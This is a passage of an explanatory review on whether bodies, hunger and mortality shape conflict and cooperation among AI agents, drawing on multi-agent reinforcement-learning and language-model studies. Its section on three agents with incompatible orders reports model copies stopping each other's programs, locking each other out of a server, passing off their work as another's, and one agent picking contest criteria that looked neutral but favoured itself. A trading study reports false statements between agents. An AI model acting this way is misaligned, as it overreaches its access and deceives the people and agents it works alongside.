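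The agents, not the experimenters, determined the level of scarcity in this experiment. They created scarcity by overharvesting and relieved it by attacking each other. Someone who saw only the fully trained agents would see frequent attacks even though apples were plentiful, and might conclude that scarcity had played no part. The same problem could arise in a test of embodiment if agents that need energy to keep running eat more and so leave less food to grow back.

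Loukides recommends taking away the weapon. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents could no longer shoot each other, but they learned to harvest apples much less sustainably. This doesn't mean that shooting is a good way to manage a shared resource, because these agents couldn't talk or make agreements, and the beam was their only means of keeping others away from the apples.

Agents that understand the resource better may still attack other agents. Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023), in *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents that learned to predict how their game would unfold. When one apple was left, these agents waited for more to grow, whereas agents that made no predictions kept emptying the patch. But the futures that the predicting agents foresaw included attacks on the other agent.

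Whether agents keep using a beam also depends on how they learn. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compared learning algorithms in another apple-harvesting game, and under all but two of them, agents had nearly stopped firing by the end of training. Researchers still include beams. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), for example, gives language-model agents one that puts a rival out of action for 12 steps.

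### Language models with a shared supply

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave language models a similar problem without a weapon. In the fishing version of their simulation, GovSim, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose how much to catch and then talk, and then the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If less than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good.

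The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs across fishing and two equivalent scenarios. Piatti and colleagues call this the survival rate, meaning the survival of the resource. The agents can't starve. They also can't attack each other, so GovSim measures failure to share rather than conflict.

Changes unrelated to bodies made a large difference. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more. The stock lasted four months longer on average when agents were reminded each month that it would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which suggests that many of them hadn't worked out the consequences of their catch. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four established agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

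Some groups of language models avoid emptying the store. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) used a game with a similar doubling resource, and agents of equal power kept the resource near its maximum. It collapsed earlier and more often when some agents had more power than others.

Unlike GovSim, *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested different levels of scarcity. It changed only the rate at which a shared store of electricity renewed itself. Four copies of a model each ran a household that had its own battery and could draw on the store. Together, the households needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the store. Depending on the condition, it could regain at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours a day.

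In all three model families tested, the agents maintained the store at the two higher rates but drew it down too far at the two lower ones, which reduced their own later supply. They could have avoided this, since a policy the researchers computed preserved the store at every rate.

On the whole, the agents seem to have kept asking for what they needed as the supply shrank, rather than becoming greedier. At the lowest rate, requests over the first twelve nights averaged 1.21 times the most that the store could regain. That is about 11.1 kilowatt-hours, almost exactly what the households needed, though the families ranged from about 9.5 to 13.6. The store would have run down faster even if the agents' behaviour had not changed.

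These households couldn't attack each other, so the study can't show whether scarcity increases attacks between language-model agents. Evidence from simulations with more ways to do harm is mixed. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), trading agents that were low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending misaligned messages, such as false statements to other traders. When the messages were labelled more strictly, the ratio fell to 1.10, which is compatible with no effect. The study also didn't assign which agents ran low, so those that did may have differed in other ways. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a survival simulation, halving the available work had mixed results. In another, *TerraLingua* (2026), aggression was highest when food was plentiful.

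### Three agents with incompatible orders

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a conflict between agents that had not been given weapons. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate a Python program on a shared server, each into a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 such episodes for each model it tested.

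More computing power would not have resolved this dispute, because the agents' goals were incompatible. All the models soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when in fact each was following its own instructions. They stopped one another's programs, cut off one another's access to the server and disguised their own work as someone else's.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one agent gave up, the agents agreed on a truce, or the conflict was never settled. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer model, 98% ended in a truce.

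In many of the truces, the agents removed their sabotage, explained that they had conflicting orders and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers gave up their assignments. However, one agent looked for contest criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own language.

The 98% figure describes how runs ended, so it shouldn't be read as a rate of peaceful behaviour. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done. Such a run contains both an attack and a truce under the definition of conflict used here, and an experiment should record both.

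Loukides's advice is hard to apply in this case. The agents had administrator privileges on the server, which are normal for this kind of work, and they used them against each other. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, but the agents would still have had orders that only one of them could carry out.

Were these agents bodiless? The table compares them with the agents in Gathering, using the components of embodiment set out earlier.

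| Component | Agents in Gathering | Agents on Anthropic's server |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Each has a position on the grid | Each has its own virtual machine, but all work on one server |
| Local sensing | Each sees part of the map | Each must find out that the others exist |
| Running costs | None | None, apart from the four-hour limit |
| Damage that impairs action | Two hits cause a temporary removal | Others can cut off access and stop programs |
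| Irreversible death | None | None |
| Inability to be restored | None, since players return after a time-out | None built in, since agents can reverse a lockout |
| Sensing one's own state | No energy or injury to sense | An agent can discover that it has lost access |

The agents on the server attacked one another even though they had no bodies and could not go hungry or die. Conflict between artificial agents therefore doesn't require a body, hunger or mortality, and software can have things to fight over.

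Under the definition used here, these agents did have one bodily property, because others could take away their ability to act on the server. Someone who thinks conflict requires a body could cite this property in reply. But almost any program that works on a shared machine has it, so the reply gives no reason to expect software agents to be peaceful.

An experiment could test even this weaker claim. Suppose nobody can disable an agent's access, and the worst an agent can do is replace the current version of the program with its own. If the agents kept overwriting each other's work, they would be in conflict even though none of them could reduce another's ability to act.

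We can't estimate from the study how much a body would raise or lower the *rate* of conflict, because every episode combined incompatible orders with the possibility of being locked out. Anthropic would have needed otherwise identical runs with protected accounts to estimate the effect of that vulnerability, and runs that added hunger or death to estimate theirs.

All of these runs would have to use the same model, since changing the model alone turned the usual ending from force or stalemate into a truce.

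### Crowding without hostility

Anthropic also asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. Agents with no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117 jobs.

The agents in the queue harmed each other a great deal, but nothing suggests that any of them meant to. Each was trying to get its own jobs done, and repeating a rejected request is reasonable when no other agent does the same. An experiment should record this kind of congestion separately from attacks. Otherwise, a count of blocked jobs would make the queue look far more hostile than the fight over the server.

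Agents can crowd one resource even when another has room. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 language-model agents choose between a server that could process six jobs a round and one that could process two. With one model, when the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 first chose the larger server. The ten whose requests failed then moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back.

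In another test, nine agents remained for the last round, and they were told that the larger server had just recovered from a failure. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose the larger server in every run where they were also told how recovery worked. In each of those runs, six jobs succeeded and the smaller server went unused. Any one of the nine could have raised its chance of success from 6 in 9 to 100% by switching to the smaller server.

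How scarcity affects crowding depends on how the agents choose. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents built on small language models competed for a resource with room for between one and six of them. When there was room for fewer than about half the group, groups that combined different models with learning overloaded the resource more often than agents that chose at random, but they overloaded it less often when there was more room.

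However, the random agents had an advantage. Johnson made their chance of trying for the resource equal to its capacity divided by the number of agents, whereas the other agents did not know the capacity. He also describes some groups as splitting into tribes, but a rule he added sorted the agents into those tribes, and the agents could not attack one another.

Ezaki and colleagues found that giving agents different numbers, without saying what the numbers were for, could reduce crowding. With two of the models, groups whose members had different numbers spread their requests better and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number.

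That result matters for tests of embodiment, which will usually compare copies of one model. Copies in different positions see different surroundings and may have different servers or food sources nearby. This alone could stop them from all making the same choice, so giving them positions might reduce collisions even if they remained invulnerable. A suitable control would be a group of agents without positions, each with a different number.

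## How do lasting identity, memory and repeated meetings affect the comparison?

In the crowding experiment, different numbers could lead copies of one model to make different choices. If a copy keeps its number between meetings, other agents can also recognise it and then avoid it, retaliate against it or warn each other about it.

A body usually makes an agent recognisable from one meeting to the next without anyone adding an ID number. An agent on the grid occupies one square and moves one step at a time, so its neighbour can keep it in view and know that the agent coming closer is the one that fired earlier. Damage makes it easier to recognise. It also stays linked to its past actions, because it can't be in two places at once or leave its body behind after cheating another agent.

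Software agents often lack a lasting identity or memory. An operator can run ten copies of an agent, restart it with an empty memory or give it a new account name. But a trading program can keep one account and a full log for years, and fifty robots from the same factory may be impossible to tell apart. Experimenters can therefore give bodiless agents a lasting identity, or remove it from embodied ones. If they compare embodied agents that know each other with bodiless agents that don't, they will measure the effect of acquaintance together with the effect of having a body.

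### Four separate switches

Being a lasting individual involves at least four things, and an experimenter can set each of them by a rule.

| Switch | On | Off | What it lets agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Each agent keeps one label in every meeting | Agents get new random labels before each meeting | Single out the agent that harmed them |
| Private memory | An agent can read a record of its own past meetings | An agent starts each meeting with no record | React to what happened to them |
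| Public reputation | An agent can read how its partner treated others | An agent sees only its own record | React to what happened to someone else |
| Repeated meetings | The same two agents keep meeting | Each meeting brings a different partner | Reward or punish a partner in person later |

Suppose one agent on the grid freezes another. If the victim has a memory but the agents have no fixed labels, it can remember being frozen but not identify which agent did it, so it may come to distrust all of them. If the labels are fixed but the victim has no memory, it will not recognize the attacker when they meet again. If the two meet repeatedly and neither has a memory, they cannot use what happened in earlier meetings to decide how to act in later ones.

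Some of the switches depend on each other. An agent can have a reputation only if others can identify it. With only two agents on the grid, hiding the labels has no effect because the victim can work out who fired. An experiment that varies identity therefore needs at least three agents.

### How the prospect of another meeting supports cooperation

Repeated meetings matter even to agents that care only about their own score. The standard argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma. Each player gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets the lowest payoff. With *T* = 3, *R* = 2 and *P* = 1, defecting is better in a single meeting, whatever the other player does.

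Now let the same two players meet repeatedly, and let δ be the probability that another round follows each one. Both players cooperate until the other defects, and from then on they defect for ever. A player who always cooperates can expect

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets *T* once and then *P* in every later round:

*T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ).

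Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs the threshold is (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. Milder retaliation can't support steady cooperation below that value, because endless defection is the worst one player can do to the other in this game.

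The risk of death makes another round less likely. In an invented example, suppose δ is 0.6 and each agent has a 10% risk of dying after each round, whatever either of them does. Suppose also that both agents' payoffs are zero once either has died. The probability that the game continues and both agents survive to play another round is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486.

| Agents | δ | Effective chance of another round | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
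|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both immortal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| One mortal | 0.6 | 0.54 | 4.35 | 4.17 |
| Both mortal | 0.6 | 0.486 | 3.89 | 3.95 |
| Both mortal, longer game | 0.741 | 0.6 | 5.00 | 4.50 |

When both agents are mortal, the threat of retaliation no longer makes cooperation worthwhile, because they are less likely to meet again. Neither has become more hostile or has more reason to fear the other. Raising δ to about 0.74 gives the mortal pair the same chance of another round as the immortal pair, which makes cooperation worthwhile again. Without this adjustment, an experimenter could easily report, wrongly, that mortality had made the agents selfish.

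In this example, making only one agent mortal might not reveal the effect, because the chance of another round is then 0.54, which is still above the threshold.

The assumption of zero payoffs is stronger than necessary. If a survivor went on to earn a fixed amount, the values of cooperating and defecting would rise equally, and the threshold would stay the same. The threshold would change if defecting could kill, because a defector might then remove the only agent able to retaliate and keep the food for itself. This is much closer to what happens on the grid.

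A shorter future should encourage defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where a defector gains immediately and loses later. But it should discourage attacks in Gathering, the apple game with the beam, because an attacker benefits from a hit only later.

Agents that can die may cooperate less because death cuts their repeated games short. A simple comparison of agents with and without bodies would count this lost cooperation as an effect of the body, even though a server that ended games more often would have the same effect on agents that couldn't die.

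### Regular partners and strangers with a record

The formula describes players who calculate perfectly. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language-model agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, under several arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile. They told each agent to maximise its own points. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above, and three other social dilemmas. In the public goods game, players decide whether to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. In the trust game, one player can invest and the other can share the returns or keep them. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a price and gains by naming one slightly lower than the other's.

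When the agents met only once, nearly all defected, usually every time. The exception was GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods. The table gives average payoffs across the four games, not rates of cooperation, on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | What the players have to go on | Average payoff |
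|---|---|---|
| Single meeting | Only the rules | 0.07 |
| Repetition with the same partner | The last three rounds together | 0.59 |
| Reputation with changing partners | The new partner's last three rounds | 0.32 |
| Wider reputation with changing partners | Also how that partner's earlier partners had behaved | 0.23 |
| Mediation | The published plan of a mediator that can play for them | 0.70 |
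| Contracts | An agreement on payments that depend on what each player does | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues found that agents with a regular partner did better than agents that met a stranger with a visible record, although both figures have a margin of about 0.14 either way. This difference could confound experiments on embodiment. Agents with a location deal mostly with their neighbours, so they tend to have regular partners, while a program without a location may meet anyone on the network. If the embodied agents cooperated more, the cause might be their regular partners rather than their bodies' needs and weaknesses.

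However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated meetings, because the agents also read different histories. Those with regular partners read about their own past rounds, while the others read about a stranger's dealings with third parties. Separating the two effects would require further conditions, such as one in which regular partners can also read about each other's dealings with others.

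The average payoff was slightly lower when agents had more information about strangers, even though the wider record included context that might explain a past defection, such as that the partner had been punishing a cheat. In both reputation arrangements, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. This may partly reflect timing, since partners without a record appear only at the start.

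Mediation and contracts worked in a single meeting, without memory or any prospect of meeting again. A mediator might promise to cooperate on a player's behalf if the other player also delegates to it, and to defect otherwise. A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator gives the cooperator 2 points. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, it earns 2 points, while defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1. Against a defector, it earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting earns 1.

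A lasting identity can support cooperation, but so can enforceable commitments. These may be easier for software agents to make than for robots, since a program can hand its decision to another program. If only the bodiless agents in an experiment could make such commitments, they might look more peaceful for that reason alone.

#### What the formula leaves out

According to the formula, a higher δ should make cooperation easier to sustain. Tewolde and colleagues used 0.8 in their main experiments and also tried 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. Repetition worked about equally well at all three values, and reputation worked slightly better when δ was lower. The similar results under repetition are consistent with the formula, because all three values lie above 0.5. But given these results, we can't assume the models would stop cooperating at 0.486, where the formula predicts they would.

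The threshold also marks only where cooperation becomes possible for self-interested players. Tewolde and colleagues point out that unconditional defection by everyone remains stable under every arrangement they tested. Matching δ between mortal and immortal agents removes one reason for them to behave differently, but an experiment has to measure how much that reason affects a particular model's behavior.

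Death may also change which agents make up the population. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models became more common or rarer depending on how well they scored. The average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99 when agents met repeatedly, but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 when they met only once. An experiment that replaces dead agents with copies of successful survivors adds this kind of selection to the effect of mortality. Whether selection helps cooperation would then depend on whether agents meet again.

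In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other gains 2. Defecting means withholding help, so the results can't establish that agents with regular partners would fire a beam less often.

### When a longer memory makes agents less cooperative

Tewolde and colleagues varied memory only between two and four rounds, which made little difference when games were repeated. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range, letting agents read the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The agents were copies of one model and played the same four kinds of game with each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. Partners never changed, so the agents had lasting identities and repeated meetings at every memory length.

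The study tested seven open-weight models in four games, giving 28 combinations of model and game. Cooperation declined in 18 of them as the history grew longer. When the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds in the trust game, cooperation fell by only 3 percentage points for Mistral-7B but by 85 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Liu and colleagues call the other ten combinations immune because cooperation stayed high throughout 2 to 80 rounds, the range they concentrated on. The label is misleading for agents with no history. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in four of the 28 combinations.

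| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods ("immune") | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

A short memory raised cooperation in all four rows, as the theory of retaliation would suggest, because a player can't punish a defection it doesn't remember. A long memory erased most of that gain in three rows and none of it in the fourth. A model that resists this decline in one game may not resist it in another. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost perfectly in public goods, but its cooperation fell to 6.9% in the trust game with 80 rounds of history.

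#### The length of the record or its contents?

A longer history also makes the prompt longer, and language models might simply handle long prompts badly. Liu and colleagues tested this in the trust game by keeping the record at 80 rounds but replacing all but the most recent real rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated.

When the record contained 2 real rounds and 78 invented ones, Llama-3.3-70B went from cooperating in 6.9% of its choices to 97.4%. Gemma-3-12B rose from 9.5% to 84.0%, GPT-OSS-20B from 3.4% to 36.3%, and Mistral-7B by only about 11 percentage points. Most models recovered less as the number of real rounds increased, and the improvement was much smaller with 40.

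Prompt length stayed the same, so it alone can't explain these differences. The models were reacting to the record of defections. The test also shows how easily a false record can restore cooperation, which makes false records a risk as well as a remedy.

In tests of embodiment, the contents of memory matter more than its length. If two groups of agents on the grid both remember 80 turns but only one group can suffer damage, that group's memory will fill up with injuries, failed moves and urgent repairs. If the vulnerable agents then attack more, they may be reacting to their present weakness or to the many past wrongs they remember.

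An experimenter could borrow the method of Liu and colleagues and give both groups the same invented record. The experimenter would then observe only the next few turns, because the agents would soon write different records of their own. If the groups still behaved differently, the cause would have to be something other than the remembered events.

#### Agents with unequal memories

Liu and colleagues also paired agents that remembered 2 rounds with agents that remembered 80. In the trust game, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated more in all five models they tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points.

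The players' different roles in the trust game may account for part of the gap, because the agent with the long memory was the second player in every reported pair. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues used, and on which Liu and colleagues modelled theirs, the second player raises its payoff from 10 to 20 by betraying a cooperative partner, whereas the first player would drop from 10 to 6 by doing the same.

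The public goods game avoids this problem, since its three players have identical payoffs. In one setup, an agent with a short memory played two with long memories. With GPT-OSS-20B, the short-memory agent cooperated 37.7% of the time and the others 5.0%. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 70.6% and 48.8%. The two Llama models showed almost no gap. Adding agents with long memories didn't always lower group cooperation. For Llama-4-Scout, average cooperation was about 83% when all three agents had short memories and about 90% when two had long ones, although the second figure varied considerably between runs.

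In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the models to write an explanation before each choice. A long memory usually reduced cooperation less when the models gave only their choice. With 80 rounds of history in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its choice, compared with 6.9% of rounds when it wrote out its reasoning. But GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell to 1.6% in the same game even without written reasoning, so spelling out past wrongs can't be the whole explanation.

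Liu and colleagues suspect that cooperation survives when a model reasons about the future rather than the past. They trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking explanations from the public goods game, which raised its cooperation rate when it was given 80 rounds of history by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. They chose the explanations for their forward-looking style, but 98% of the explanations in that style ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may mainly have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. Cooperation rose in games with different action labels, which suggests that the model hadn't just memorised an answer.

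### When removing the history changes almost nothing

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, found that memory hardly affected cooperation. Pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds. All ran on a small language model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, and each was prompted with one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Agents cooperated in 49.0% of their choices when they had a record of past rounds and 49.3% when they didn't.

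The personality prompts probably explain much of this. Agents described as "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%. When Qiu removed all personality information but kept the history, cooperation fell to 7.4%. A few sentences about personality affected cooperation far more than any record of the partner's actions did. An experiment that gives its agents strong personalities could therefore miss an effect of memory that would appear in other agents.

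The averages could also hide changes in opposite directions. A record might help two friendly agents settle into cooperation and help a wary agent stop cooperating with an exploiter. If these changes were equally large, the overall cooperation rate would stay the same.

In another version, Qiu gave agents no personality of their own but showed them their partner's personality type. The agents cooperated more with "feeling" types and less with "thinking" types, so a label can work like a reputation even without a record of past behavior. Words such as "robot" or "mortal" might have the same effect in an experiment on embodiment, so experimenters need to control how agents are described to each other as well as their records.

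Information about the wider group had a large effect on cooperation. Qiu placed 50 agents in networks where each played separately against its neighbours. Each agent remembered its dealings with them and read what share of them had cooperated in the last round. When Qiu removed that last piece of information, the share of pairs in which both agents cooperated roughly halved in three of the four networks (from 47.8% to 24.2% in a regular network, for example) and fell by about a third in the other.

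The agents in Qiu's networks still had their private histories, but these did not make up for the missing public information about their neighbourhood. That information was less than a full reputation, because it gave an average and did not identify culprits. Removing it had a very different effect from removing the private record in Qiu's pairs, so private memory and public information need separate controls.

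More memory can therefore either increase or reduce cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B's results in the prisoner's dilemma show how a difference in memory could make bodies seem to affect cooperation even if they had no effect. If an experimenter gave embodied agents two rounds of memory and bodiless agents none, the embodied agents might cooperate 92% of the time and the bodiless ones 47%, so bodies would seem to increase cooperation. If the embodied agents had 80 rounds of memory instead, they might cooperate only 21% of the time, and bodies would seem to reduce cooperation.

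## What happens when learning agents are given needs and vulnerable bodies?

Suppose two groups of agents have the same memories and the same partners, but only one group gets hungry. A falling energy reading changes what a reinforcement-learning agent learns only if it affects the agent's reward, now or later. Anyone who wants to make an agent hungry therefore has to decide how its energy level affects its reward.

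Homeostatic reinforcement learning does this directly. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent with an internal state, such as its energy level, and a set point, the value that is best for its body. The drive *D* measures how far the internal state is from the set point. The agent's reward at each step is the reduction in its drive,

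*r* = β(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁),

where β is a constant that sets the scale.

In one task discussed below, the set point is 0, *D* is the square of the energy level, and β is 100. Each step uses 0.003 units of energy and a meal adds 0.1. An agent at −0.5 that eats moves to −0.403, so its drive falls from 0.25 to about 0.162 and its reward is about 8.8. If it ate the same meal at the set point, it would overshoot to 0.097 and receive about −0.9.

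In Gathering, each apple was worth 1 point no matter how many the agent had already collected, but a homeostatic agent has a stronger reason to take food when it is starving and no reason when it is full. Giving agents needs could therefore raise or lower the number of attacks, depending on how well fed they are.

If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, its total reward is

β[*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)].

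The agent can't change *D*₀, so it does best by keeping its drive low from then on. Yoshida and colleagues note that this equivalence between earning reward and staying near the set point depends on discounting.

### Feeding a hungry partner

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether such agents would feed each other. Their simplest task imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, while the other, the Partner, has none and can't act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low, and a High agent has a 10% chance of becoming Low at each step unless it is fed. At every step the Possessor chooses EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's energy to High. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and the program resets both.

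Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 runs of each:

- None: the Possessor responds only to its own energy.
- Cognitive empathy: it can also observe the Partner's energy, but its drive is unaffected.
- Affective empathy: it can't observe the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive is added to its own, so *D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 *D*(Partner).
- Full empathy: it observes the Partner's energy, and its drive includes half of the Partner's.

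In the none and cognitive conditions, the Possessor rarely passed food, and episodes did not get longer with training. In the affective and full conditions, it learned to share, and episodes became long. In the affective condition, where it couldn't see the Partner's state, the Possessor passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it. In the full condition, it was better at passing food when the Partner was Low.

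An uncoupled Possessor should always eat, because eating makes it High if it is Low and keeps it High if it is already High. Passing leaves a Low Possessor Low and exposes a High one to the 10% risk. The drive in this task is about 0.05 when an agent is High and 3.00 when it is Low, a difference of 2.94. The table gives the expected reward for the next step, with β set to 1 for simplicity.

| Possessor and Partner | Uncoupled: EAT | Uncoupled: PASS | Coupled: EAT | Coupled: PASS |
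|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, High | 0 | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| High, Low | 0 | −0.29 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Low, High | 2.94 | 0 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Low, Low | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 | 1.47 |

Coupling changes the better choice only when the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. Even the coupled agent feeds itself first if both are hungry.

The Possessor loses very little by sharing in this task. If it becomes Low after passing food, it loses 2.94 but gets it back with its next meal. Yoshida and Man's agents used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so an uncoupled Possessor loses about 0.1 × 2.94 × 0.01 = 0.003 on average each time it shares, and it gains nothing.

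#### The same result with moving agents

In a second task, the Possessor moved along a row of five squares with food at one end and the Partner at the other. To share, the Possessor had to fetch food and carry it past the point where it could have eaten the food itself. Energy was now continuous, with the numbers used in the example above. In a third task, both agents moved around a two-dimensional field, and either could collect, eat or pass food. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 couldn't move until the other fed it. Accidents also disabled agents at random, with probability 0.0005 per step. In both tasks, agents again learned to share only when their drives were coupled.

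The field is the closest of the three to a test of shared vulnerability, because either agent might later need rescuing. But this gave an uncoupled agent only a weak incentive to keep its partner alive. Accidents were rare, about one per agent in 2,000 steps, and with a discount of 0.99 a reward 300 steps away counts for only 5% of its value. The result doesn't refute Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument that vulnerable agents will come to protect one another, because their argument is about far-sighted agents. A discount of 0.999 would raise the 5% to 74% and make the test fairer.

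Yoshida and Man also removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy. Each agent instead displayed an "emotional expression", five numbers computed from its energy. The Possessor learned to read its own expressions and applied the same decoder to the Partner's. With trained decoders, episodes in the row of squares lasted about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average when drives were coupled and about 350 when they weren't. A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would last 333 steps, so the uncoupled Possessors probably gave their Partners little or no food.

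Coupling helped even when the decoder was untrained and its readings were essentially arbitrary. Those episodes averaged between 1,100 and 1,600 steps. Yoshida and Man suggest that the continuous energy scale may be responsible, since the effect did not appear in the simplest task.

### What the comparison isolates

All the agents in these experiments had needs, including those in the "none" condition. The experiments therefore measure how coupling affects agents that have needs, but can't show whether needs themselves make agents more or less generous. Testing that would require agents without needs, both coupled and uncoupled.

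A crude version of that missing control arm would give the Possessor 1 point for each meal it eats and, if coupled, half a point for each meal the Partner eats. The Possessor would never share, because it would always score more by eating a meal than by giving it away. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents shared because a full agent gains nothing from another meal. Needs might therefore have *helped* sharing in their experiments, by limiting how much the Possessor gained from eating. A score can be limited in the same way, so a better control would give bodiless agents no points for a second meal soon after the first. If they shared as often as the agents with needs, the limit would be enough to explain the sharing without a body.

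None of the agents could attack, so the tasks measured sharing, not conflict. An experimenter could study conflict in the two-dimensional field by adding an action that lets one agent snatch food the other is holding.

Coupling might not prevent such theft. If a thief eats a meal that its partner would otherwise have eaten, it gains the full value of its own relief and forgoes half the value of its partner's. An agent maximizing immediate reward would therefore rob a partner as hungry as itself, and hold back only when the partner was roughly twice as far below the set point as it is. The same coupling could make agents generous in the published tasks but lead them to steal in a task that allowed it.

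Death carried no lasting penalty either. When an agent starved, the program reset both agents and training continued. In the food-sharing task, even the end of the episode didn't reduce an uncoupled Possessor's total reward. If it ate at every step, its energy stayed High, its drive didn't change and its reward was 0 per step, so its total was 0 whether the episode lasted 20 steps or 2,000.

An experimenter could reward survival with a small bonus for each step alive, then test the trained agents in a single life without a reset. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 per step makes an indefinitely long future worth about 1 point, far more than the 0.003 lost by sharing. An uncoupled Possessor might then feed the Partner only because the Partner's death would end the episode for both. To distinguish this from concern for the Partner, another arm of the experiment would let the Possessor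 live on after the Partner died.

The coupling also changes the reward. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes it as a term in the individual's reward function. The Possessor helped because the experimenters rewarded it for the Partner's recovery. The study did find that seeing a partner's need did not by itself produce help, and that agents could learn to recognise the need from outward signs. But it gives no evidence that vulnerable bodies produce this coupling on their own.

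The two agents could instead be linked physically. For example, they could share one battery, with each rewarded only for its own condition. If they then learned to look after each other, their physical dependence would explain it.

### Adding a need changes the reward

Rewards can cause the same problem as coupling. If bodiless agents get 1 point per apple and embodied agents get homeostatic rewards, the two groups pursue different goals. An embodied agent gains 8.8 from a meal when it is at −0.5 but loses 0.9 from the same meal at its set point. If it had a weapon, it might attack others when starving and leave them alone when full. A program without a body could behave the same way if it had a daily quota of jobs and its reward depended on how far behind it was.

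Yoshida and colleagues propose defining reward for living beings as drive reduction, so in their view hunger is this change of reward. An experiment that only compares agents with and without bodies can therefore keep the change, but one that tests what the body adds beyond the need has to control for it.

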